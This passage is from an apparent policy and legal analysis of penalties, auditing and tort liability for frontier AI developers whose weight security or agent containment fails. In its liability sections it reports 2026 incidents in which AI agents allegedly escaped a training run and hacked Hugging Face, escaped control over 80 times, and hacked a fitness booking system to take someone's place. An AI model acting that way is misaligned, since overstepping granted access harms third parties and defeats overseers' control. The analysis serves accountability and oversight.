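| Text | Status | What it penalizes | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Breaking the plan, failing to publish or report, false statements | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law | Much the same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
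| Illinois SB 315 | Law | The same, and skipping the audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act | Law | Breaching the developer's duties, including inadequate cybersecurity | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, plan and verification | Bill | Breaking the plan, skipping an audit or assessment, denying an IVO access | $1 million per violation, counted again each day |
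| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Bill | Defying an order | $10 million per violation per day; willful violations are crimes |
| Mitch and colleagues' government regime | Illustration only | Security failures that the developer doesn't repair | From $100,000 to more than $10 million, with a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue |

A single $1 million fine under state law would mostly embarrass a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, since it equals about ten minutes of sales. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, which could change a board's mind about a security budget.

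How a court counts violations could matter more than the maximum penalty per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one violation of a plan under California's law. If a company skipped its two-person rule for 200 exports of weights, the maximum might be $1 million or $200 million, depending on whether the court counted one violation or 200. The House bill is clearer because it counts by the day, so a 30-day lapse would cost up to $30 million. State laws should count violations the same way.

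A cap tied to revenue protects smaller companies, but it can also weaken a daily fine. Under the example figures from Mitch and colleagues, the fine for a critical violation starts at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day. A company with $600 million in revenue would reach a 2 percent cap, $12 million, on the first day. After that, fixing the problem quickly would not reduce its fine, and only a suspension would add pressure.

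### What outsiders can learn from the published plans

Researchers can grade a plan without access to the company. Stelling and colleagues did this for 12 developers in four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. They published 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasoning, so a company that objects to a score can see the basis for it.

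The researchers also combined the best score any company earned on each criterion into an imaginary plan, which scored 54 percent. A company with the median score of 18 percent could therefore triple it by copying commitments its competitors have already made. The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary plan scored 75 percent and the median company 20. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. No company scored as high as 25 percent on stating how much risk it will accept, which makes adequacy very hard to judge because an examiner needs to know what the protection is supposed to achieve.

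The study uses "containment" to mean information security that keeps a model from being stolen or copying itself out, and "deployment measures" to mean safeguards against misuse. Both belong to risk treatment, where the median score was 21 percent. A low score means a reader can't tell from the plan what protection the company will have when a model becomes dangerous. The company's servers may still be hard to break into, because a company may do more than it writes down and has good reasons to be vague about security.

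A high score also doesn't prove that the safeguards work, because the study grades whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Anthropic's plan had the top score at a time when the company's bioweapon filters were not running on contractors' chats.

The percentages also depend on the benchmark. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies, and they took their criteria from an earlier paper by one of them. Another group might choose different criteria or weights, so the comparison between companies is more informative than the absolute scores. A study like this is a cheap way for a regulator to decide which questions to ask first, but it can't replace an inspection.

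### How checking fails

**The developer pays the examiner.** The House bill bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The problem is worse than in ordinary accounting because there are few clients. If five developers buy audits, an auditor who offends one may lose a fifth of the market. For IVOs, the bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to regulations and doesn't repeat the ban on result-based fees.

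The best remedy is for a regulator to collect the fees and assign each developer an examiner for a fixed, non-renewable term of, say, three years. The developer would still pay for the examination but could not choose someone lenient. However, each new examiner would need months to learn the company's systems and would add to the number of people who know how its defenses work.

**Too few people can judge whether a developer could withstand a foreign intelligence service.** An examiner needs people who know how such services operate, and much of that knowledge is classified. The House bill lets an IVO hire specialist subcontractors while remaining responsible for their work. But very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if none qualified.

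Mitch and colleagues suggest using testers from the National Security Agency or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who already test defense contractors for free. Congress could require such a test for any very large developer that has no IVO by a fixed date. Those testers would have less time to protect government networks, and some foreign customers would dislike having an American spy agency work inside the company.

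Redactions can hide a plan's weak points. A developer may black out the page showing that a customer-facing server has no limit on outbound traffic, and call it a cybersecurity redaction. That may be true, since the page would help a thief, but readers of the public version can't tell whether the hidden text describes a strong safeguard or a missing one.

Someone independent therefore has to read the unredacted text. For IVO reports, the House bill lets federal or participating state attorneys general challenge a redaction, and the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. The bill has no such procedure for compliance audits. The audit section is also inconsistent about what the government receives. One clause gives the Under Secretary only a redacted audit report on request, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. Congress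 should keep the second rule and delete the first. Reviewing redactions takes skilled staff, and challenges will delay some reports, but knowing what was redacted is worth the delay.

**The company rewrites its plan after a breach.** A developer that has just broken a commitment can weaken it, publish a justification and present the new version as its policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. An outsider may not notice such changes without a log of them.

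An examiner should use the version of the plan in force on the day of the event. The House bill would help by requiring a very large developer to file the plan that applied during the period under assessment. A law could go further and delay any change that weakens protection until 60 days after notice to the regulator, while letting changes that strengthen it take effect at once. But some changes weaken protection in one way and strengthen it in another. For example, replacing two-person approval with an automated check might or might not be safer, and the company would have to keep the old control running until someone decided whether it was.

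### Publishing the plan without helping attackers

Developers reasonably object to this checking because a detailed plan could also help thieves. A spy could use it to learn which sites hold the weights, how much data can leave each day before an alarm sounds, and which repairs are overdue.

Confidential filing resolves most of the objection. The public version can name the attackers the developer means to withstand, the person responsible for each control and how often outsiders test it. The regulator's version can add the limits and test results. Details of unrepaired flaws can stay on the company's premises, where examiners read them without taking copies. The House bill allows such restrictions on compliance auditors and exempts IVO material held by the government from freedom-of-information requests.

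Filing in confidence creates a new target for theft, though. An IVO that served three developers would hold a list of the weaknesses of all three, and the bill would make it keep unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years. State attackers might find it easier to steal from the IVO than from any of its clients. The licensing rules should require an IVO to protect this material against the same attackers as the developer's weights, or to leave it sealed at the developer's site. But requiring strong security would keep small firms out of a market that already has too few firms, and an examiner whose notes stay with the client may struggle to prove later what the client showed them.

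When the file is confidential, the public also has to trust the people who can read it. Those people should at least publish whether each major control met the plan and whether the plan was strong enough, since this would reveal very little that could help a thief.

### Evidence an examiner should demand

- Every version of the plan since the last examination, with dates and the reason for each change.
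- The developer's list of weight copies, and a fresh scan of its systems that the examiner watches.
- Raw logs of outbound data and weight-access approvals for days that the examiner picks.
- The full reports of outside attack tests, including the budget, the time allowed, anything the testers could not touch, and every flaw still open.
- Proof that misuse safeguards ran on every way of reaching each model, including contractors' accounts and internal tools.
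- Records of serious alerts and containment tests, showing when staff paused an agent and when they told anyone it had harmed.
- The calculation behind each important limit, with the attacker the developer had in mind.
- The examiner's own contract, fees and other work for the developer, which the regulator should see as well.

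## Suing under existing law when safeguards fail

Someone injured when safeguards fail usually has to sue under state tort law to be compensated, because a regulator's fine doesn't go to the victim. The most likely claim is negligence. By early December 2026, no American court appeared to have decided whether an AI developer was negligent in losing its model's weights or letting an agent escape, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about barges, bulldozers and stolen credit card numbers.

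Suppose criminals copy a model from a developer's customer servers, strip out its safeguards and use it to attack a hospital's network. A ventilator fails and injures a patient, the attack destroys a $2 million scanner, and the café across the street loses a week's sales because the hospital closes. The patient, the hospital and the café have never dealt with the developer.

### Duty to strangers

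Under American law, people generally have a duty to take care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but they generally have no duty to control what other people do. The developer will therefore argue that the theft was someone else's crime, and the patient will argue that it happened because the developer built something dangerous and guarded it badly.

In two California Supreme Court decisions, the duty to prevent misuse by others depended heavily on what was left unguarded. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a driver left her key in the ignition, and the court held that she owed no duty to a man whom the car thief injured. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction crew left a bulldozer unlocked on a hilltop. Some young men who had been drinking started it, couldn't stop it and abandoned it, and it ran downhill and injured people. The court found a duty because a misused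 bulldozer could do exceptional damage and the owners could foresee that it would attract intruders. A model that can disable a hospital seems much closer to the bulldozer than to the car. Kierans and colleagues make a similar comparison with nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm done by third parties if their own security was inadequate.

Misuse by a paying customer is a harder case. Families and victims of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker when the company knows about a particular danger. In a suit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman says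 she reported a user who was stalking her, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. If she can prove that, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that it had no reason to act.

Duty should be easiest to establish when the developer's own agent does the damage during a test, because no criminal third party is involved and the law treats software as a tool, not as a person who can be blamed. After release, responsibility can be split. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The developer, the company that set up the agent and the user could each owe the person who lost the spot a share of the damages.

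### Breach and the Hand formula

Courts often explain carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the loss (*L*) and the burden of the precaution (*B*). Leaving out the precaution is careless if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

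The useful comparison for a single control is between its cost and the harm it would prevent. Suppose a theft of the weights would cause $5 billion in harm, and a control costing $40 million a year would halve the chance of theft.

| Yearly chance of theft | Expected yearly harm | Harm the control prevents | Is it careless to omit the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
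| 1.6% | $80 million | $40 million | Break-even |
| 0.5% | $25 million | $12.5 million | No |

The comparison must be repeated for each additional control. For a developer that starts with a 2 percent chance of theft, the first control lowers it to 1 percent. A second control that has the same price and also halves the risk would prevent only $25 million in expected harm, so the developer could reasonably do without it.

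Everything in the table depends on the probability, which nobody knows. The developer is best placed to estimate it, because the company has the access logs, the results of attack tests and perhaps a government briefing about who is targeting it. The patient has none of this until the court orders the developer to hand over documents. Each side would then hire experts, whose estimates could easily differ by a factor of four, enough to move from the top row to the bottom one. The judge will normally tell the jury to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, without mentioning the formula.

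A developer that does this calculation in advance takes some risk. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto. The jury had heard that Ford weighed the cost of a safer fuel system against the injuries it would prevent. But negligence law more or less requires such calculations, so the case should not be read as a rule against them.

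A court can hold a developer liable even if its competitors omit the same safeguard. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat decision that Kierans and colleagues cite, Hand wrote of necessary precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." OpenAI came close to arguing from custom in November 2026, when it responded to a suit by California. A spokesperson told NPR, for *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the state was singling the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab." Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but that wouldn't excuse a missing safeguard.

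Industry custom still counts as evidence, especially when the missing control is expensive or unproven. Radio receivers were cheap and available to anyone in 1932, but nobody has yet built an SL5 data center, so a developer without one could fairly point out that all its rivals lack one too. Custom also counts against a company that has fallen behind its rivals. In FAR.AI's July test, two of the four flagship models resisted every known jailbreak that the testers tried, which makes it harder for the makers of the other two to argue that better protection was impractical.

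Courts can judge some safeguard failures with little expert analysis. California alleges that on September 20, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped from a training run, but that the run continued for another two hours until people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The burden of an automatic stop is very small compared with the harm an uncontrolled agent could do on the internet. Courts can also sometimes infer carelessness from the event itself. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court need not examine its software to find fault. A court could draw a similar inference when an agent is found inside a third party's servers.

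### The security plan as evidence

A plaintiff's lawyer will compare the promises in the developer's security plan with its logs early in the case. Courts usually admit a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, but don't treat them as conclusive, partly because a company that sets itself a high standard shouldn't be worse off than one that sets none.

A published promise can also support a claim of negligent undertaking. Under that doctrine, someone who takes on the job of protecting others must use reasonable care, at least if those people relied on the protection or the lack of care increased their risk. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim. In the hospital example, the patient had probably never heard of the plan and so could not have relied on it. The hospital would have a better argument if it had read the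 developer's promises and put off buying its own defenses.

The plan may also show that the developer knew of the danger. A developer whose plan names criminal groups as likely thieves would struggle to argue that a theft by criminals was unforeseeable. California is using OpenAI's public statements in this way. The state calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable," and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that claim alongside OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot." OpenAI used the phrase after the attack, so it doesn't prove that the company foresaw it, but it would make a similar attack next year much harder to call unforeseeable.

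A careful developer can use the same document in its defense. A plan that records which attackers the company considered, what each control would cost and why it rejected some controls is the best available proof of care, provided that logs show the company followed the plan.

Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Under that rule, a plaintiff couldn't use OpenAI's new network limits to prove that its old ones were inadequate. The rule doesn't protect the alerts that OpenAI's staff received in May and June. Reports on what went wrong may not be protected either. After the bank Capital One lost customer data in 2019, a federal court made it hand over an outside firm's investigation report. The bank's lawyers had formally commissioned the report, but the court reasoned that the bank would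 have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway.

### When breaking a statute proves carelessness

The state laws on security plans make some broken promises statutory violations, which can help a victim prove carelessness under the doctrine of negligence per se. California presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption. In New York, violating a state safety statute can establish carelessness by itself, while in Illinois it is evidence of carelessness that a jury may reject.

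None of this requires a private right of action, meaning permission for individuals to sue under the statute. Only California's attorney general can collect SB 53's civil penalty, but the patient would be suing for ordinary negligence and using the violation as proof of one element. In the litigation over the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, a federal judge in Georgia let consumers base a negligence per se claim on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which individuals can't enforce. Other courts have rejected such claims, reasoning that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to officials.

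The patient would have trouble with the third condition. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and one injured patient is far short of the 50 deaths or serious injuries in its definition. The developer would add that the law is about transparency and the legislature never meant it to set a standard of care. The patient could answer that the law requires developers to comply with their plans as well as publish them, which would be pointless if its only aim were disclosure. A court could reasonably hesitate over either reading, but the third condition would be much easier to meet in a case with 60 victims.

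### Causation

The patient has to prove that the hospital attack would not have happened if the developer had taken care, and the Hand calculation doesn't establish this. The usual civil standard requires the patient to show that this is more likely than not. If the missing control would have halved the chance of theft, then half of the thefts that happen without it would have happened anyway, and the probability that it would have stopped this one is exactly 50 percent. On those figures alone the patient loses, even though omitting the control was careless. If the control would have cut the chance from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the probability rises to 75 percent. That exceeds the threshold, but many judges distrust statistics presented without other evidence.

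Evidence about the particular theft can fix this. If logs show that the thief sent out the weights over five days through a connection that the missing cap would have throttled, the general odds hardly matter. The patient also needs to show that the criminals used this developer's model and couldn't have done the same with a model anyone can download. A hidden mark in the weights would help prove which model they used, but not that a freely available one wouldn't have worked.

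If a developer failed to run monitoring software and so has no logs of how the harm occurred, a court could require it to prove that this failure did not cause the harm. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign required by law, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. Monitoring software can likewise both prevent harm and record how it happened.

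The developer can also argue that the criminals' decision to attack a hospital broke the chain of causation. Courts accept this argument when the crime was unforeseeable. They generally reject it when the risk of that crime was the reason the defendant should have taken care, as with a landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door of a building that burglars have already entered. Weight security exists to keep out thieves, so a theft is foreseeable. It is less certain whether the thieves' later crimes are too. An attack on a hospital is a foreseeable use of a model with strong cyber capabilities, but an elaborate fraud three years later, using a much altered copy, might be too remote.

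### Damage, and the rule on economic loss

The patient's injury and the hospital's ruined scanner are ordinary kinds of damage, but the café will probably get nothing. Most American courts don't let strangers recover purely economic losses in negligence, because one accident can cost thousands of businesses money, with no clear limit on liability. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to a months-long natural gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of residents from their homes. It held that local businesses that had lost their customers could not recover their lost income in negligence.

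This rule matters a great deal for AI because a cyberattack may do most of its harm by stopping work. If attackers shut down a payment network for three days, merchants might lose billions of dollars without any damage to their property. Courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. The $5 billion in the Hand calculation could therefore include a lot of harm that the developer would never have to pay for, which would weaken its financial incentive to install the control.

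### What data-breach suits predict

Suits over stolen personal data are the nearest precedent, because they also involve a company that failed to keep out a thief who then harmed other people. Courts have disagreed about whether there is a duty to protect such data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a medical center had a duty to protect its 62,000 employees' data from hackers, and that the economic loss rule didn't bar their claim. A year later, the Georgia Supreme Court found no general duty under state law to safeguard personal information.

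The litigation over the 2013 breach at the retailer Target is more useful for judging a developer that ignored alerts. Banks that had to reimburse customers and replace cards alleged that Target had switched off a security feature and failed to act on warnings while hackers were taking the data. In 2014 a federal judge let their negligence claim proceed because, if the allegations were true, Target had helped create the danger. A plaintiff could make a similar argument against a developer that turns off a model's cyber safeguards for a test and then dismisses an alert.

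Victims have also linked a theft to later harm. In *Stollenwerk v. Tri-West* (2007), burglars took hard drives containing a man's personal details, and someone began using his identity about six weeks later. A federal appeals court held that a jury could infer the link from the timing and the type of information stolen. But people who have only been put at risk often can't get damages in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself. The public would therefore have little to sue over if weights were stolen but not yet used.

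A company that loses personal data knows whose data it held and usually collected it from them, whereas the victims of a stolen model could be anyone and had entrusted nothing to the developer. *Dittman* is therefore a weaker precedent for the patient than it first appears. The patient does have a physical injury, though, which courts take more seriously than the risk of identity theft. Most large breach cases settle, so two decades of them have produced few rulings on which security controls are adequate.

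### Treating the model as a defective product

A product liability claim would spare the patient from proving that the developer was careless, and American courts let bystanders as well as buyers bring one. The theory fits best when a customer misuses a model that the company released with weak safeguards, because a developer hasn't sold a model that was stolen or escaped.

Accounts of the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, conflict. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the federal court in this suit over a teenager's suicide determined that a chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Both accounts have some basis. In May 2025 the judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, but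 she was deciding only whether the case could go forward. It settled before trial.

OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in a group of coordinated California cases, according to National Law Review, and told a Florida court in October that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Plaintiffs who blame a design feature, such as a missing classifier or a weak identity check, have some encouragement from suits against social media companies. On June 9, 2026, a California judge left in place a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that design features had harmed a young user, regardless of the content she saw (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*).

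If a court did accept that a model is a product, it might test for a defective design by asking, as judges often do, whether a safer alternative was feasible at a reasonable cost. This test is close to the Hand formula. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This rule helps victims, and it would require the company, which knows most about the probabilities, to produce them. A Senate bill called the AI LEAD Act would settle by statute whether a model is a product.

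### Treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would reach further, because it covers activities as well as sales. *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) applies the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is uncommon. Weil argues that care can't remove the risk because nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. He concedes that courts may be reluctant to put a kind of software development in the same category as blasting.

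*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) illustrates a good reason for that reluctance. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical company whose rail car had leaked a toxic liquid near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner wrote that care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. The same reasoning applies to most of the 2026 incidents, in which somebody could have checked a test environment's internet connection or answered an alert. Weil's theory is more persuasive when a model causes harm even though its developer did everything a careful company would do. No court has yet decided such a case.

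### Suits over the 2026 incidents

States and advocacy groups brought the main suits that followed the incidents, relying mostly on consumer-protection, computer-access and nuisance law. Hugging Face would have the most straightforward claim for damages, but it is not a party to the first of these suits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

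| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | Main legal basis | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida attorney general | June, with a request for an injunction after the incidents | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Consumer-protection law and common law | No new models without guardrails that a third party has approved |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) | September 29 | OpenAI | California's computer-access and unfair competition laws | No unauthorized access by agents; safer development |
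| Public Citizen and three other groups | November 12 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | California's unfair competition law | An injunction |
| California attorney general | November 16 | OpenAI | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | Changes in practice, profits and civil penalties |

LASST has to explain how a break-in at another company harmed it. The group says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. That argument is plausible because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending wasn't for the lawsuit itself. LASST will also have to address the computer-access law's requirement that a person "knowingly" enter a system without permission. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out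 of control, according to Atkins (2026) in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

Public Citizen and its allies rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly." The groups argue that the defendants have no reliable way to control their systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead describes the Hugging Face attack as the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The groups' argument would suit a claim of strict liability,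 while the state's allegations would suit negligence. A future victim who used both would need to keep them separate, because a developer can't be negligent for omitting a safeguard that doesn't exist.

California has a statute on security plans, but the title of its complaint against OpenAI cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws. Neither of these depends on a catastrophic risk, which is a practical advantage. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court upheld its use against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected it against an opioid maker in 2021.

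The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 episodes as one violation each, the two entities would owe at most $400,000 in total. Courts can count many more violations in cases about misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. The injunction is still likely to matter more to OpenAI than the money, and so might the documents the state obtains, which later plaintiffs could use. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state sued.

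### The European Union's new product rules

European victims will have a clearer product claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It defines software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet, and expressly refers to AI. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

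A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the cybersecurity requirements relevant to the product's safety. The maker can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if an update, or the lack of a security update, caused it while the software was under the maker's control. If a hacker exploits a defect, the hacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. An American plaintiff would face the argument that the criminal's intervention relieves the maker of liability, but this rule removes most of that argument.

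The directive also helps victims who lack evidence. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either point once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Courts will have to decide whether the AI Act's duty of adequate cybersecurity counts as a mandatory safety requirement under the directive.

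Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and destroyed or corrupted personal files. In the hospital example, the patient might have a claim if the fault lay in a product on the European market, but the hospital couldn't recover the cost of its scanner. Hugging Face would have met almost none of the requirements, since it is a company, the affected systems were commercial, and the model that did most of the damage had never been released. A maker can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market, which will usually protect a developer whose unreleased weights are stolen.

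A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims of that kind. The European Commission's September 2022 draft dealt with fault instead of defects. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of a duty of care had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hospital or a hacked company in Europe therefore has to rely on its own country's negligence law and rules of evidence.

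## Drafting new liability for inadequate safeguards

A legislature can give people like the hospital patient a new right to sue. Several American proposals would do this, but none is law. The drafting choices depend on each other. A broad right to sue does little for a victim who can't prove causation, and a rule about missing logs may help that victim more than removing the need to prove carelessness.

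California came closest to enacting liability for inadequate safeguards when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that it applied to the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), would let victims bring some claims based on negligence and one based on strict liability.

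The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would have courts consider a developer's security measures when deciding whether an AI model is defective. A second model bill, which the group summarized in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability, but only for the largest harms.

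Two newer proposals deal with AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan followed on October 7 with a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

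| Text | Status | Who could sue | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | California's attorney general | A breach of the act, such as a lack of reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | US and state attorneys general, individuals, classes | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect |
| Product liability model bill | Model text | Anyone whom state product law allows to sue | A defect, judged partly by security and testing |
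| Strict liability model bill | Model text | Victims, classes, the attorney general | That a frontier model caused catastrophic harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill | Attorneys general, for court orders; the bill also provides for civil liability | No reasonable safeguards, although the developer knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack |

### Who may sue

SB 1047 left enforcement to the attorney general, who could have sought damages as well as penalties. If a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million, fifty times the maximum under California's current law. But the patient would have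 had no claim under the act if the attorney general had declined the case.

The AI LEAD Act would let victims sue for themselves, but careless drafting leaves it unclear whether companies could. Its definition of "claimant" includes corporations, and a section heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A hacked company would have to persuade a judge that Congress meant to include it. Writing "any person" in that section would make clear that companies can sue.

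The two agent proposals seem to focus mainly on hacked companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says both would create claims against the operators and developers of agents over hacking incidents. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue, but it generally requires intent, and few companies intend their agents to hack anything.

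### What triggers liability

Liability can depend on the size of the harm. The strict liability model bill would apply after 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, counted per event or over any 12 months. This excludes ordinary accidents, but a small difference in harm can change what victims must prove. If an attack killed 99 people and met no other threshold, their families would have to prove carelessness, a requirement that one more death would remove. Because harm can be counted over 12 months, an early victim may not know for most of a year which rule applies.

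Like existing law, the two product liability texts are hard to apply to stolen and escaped models, because the developer hasn't sold them. Under the AI LEAD Act, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design must show that the developer could have made the product safer at the time of "sale or distribution". Under the product liability model bill, courts must consider whether security was "sufficient to prevent" theft of the weights. But the bill keeps the state's existing product law, so a developer with very poor weight security could still argue that the law doesn't apply.

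A separate trigger would avoid this:

> This section applies to harm that results from the theft of nonpublic model weights, or from unauthorized action by a model under the developer's control, whether or not the developer has released the model.

The drafter must also choose a starting date. The AI LEAD Act would cover any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, which raises due process concerns according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. New liability also can't prompt anyone to take precautions against harm that has already happened. The product liability model bill would cover only harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the AI model is older than the law. That is fair for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still add safeguards, but harsher for weights the developer published years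 ago and can't recall.

### Whether to require fault

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care. In deciding whether a developer had done so, courts would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's security plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with rivals' plans, and how rigorously the developer investigated its risks.

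The Hawley-Murphy bill also requires fault, although *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that companies should pay when they design agents "in a reckless fashion". According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, liability under the bill depends on whether a developer that knew, or had reason to know, of an agent's hacking capabilities failed to implement reasonable safeguards.

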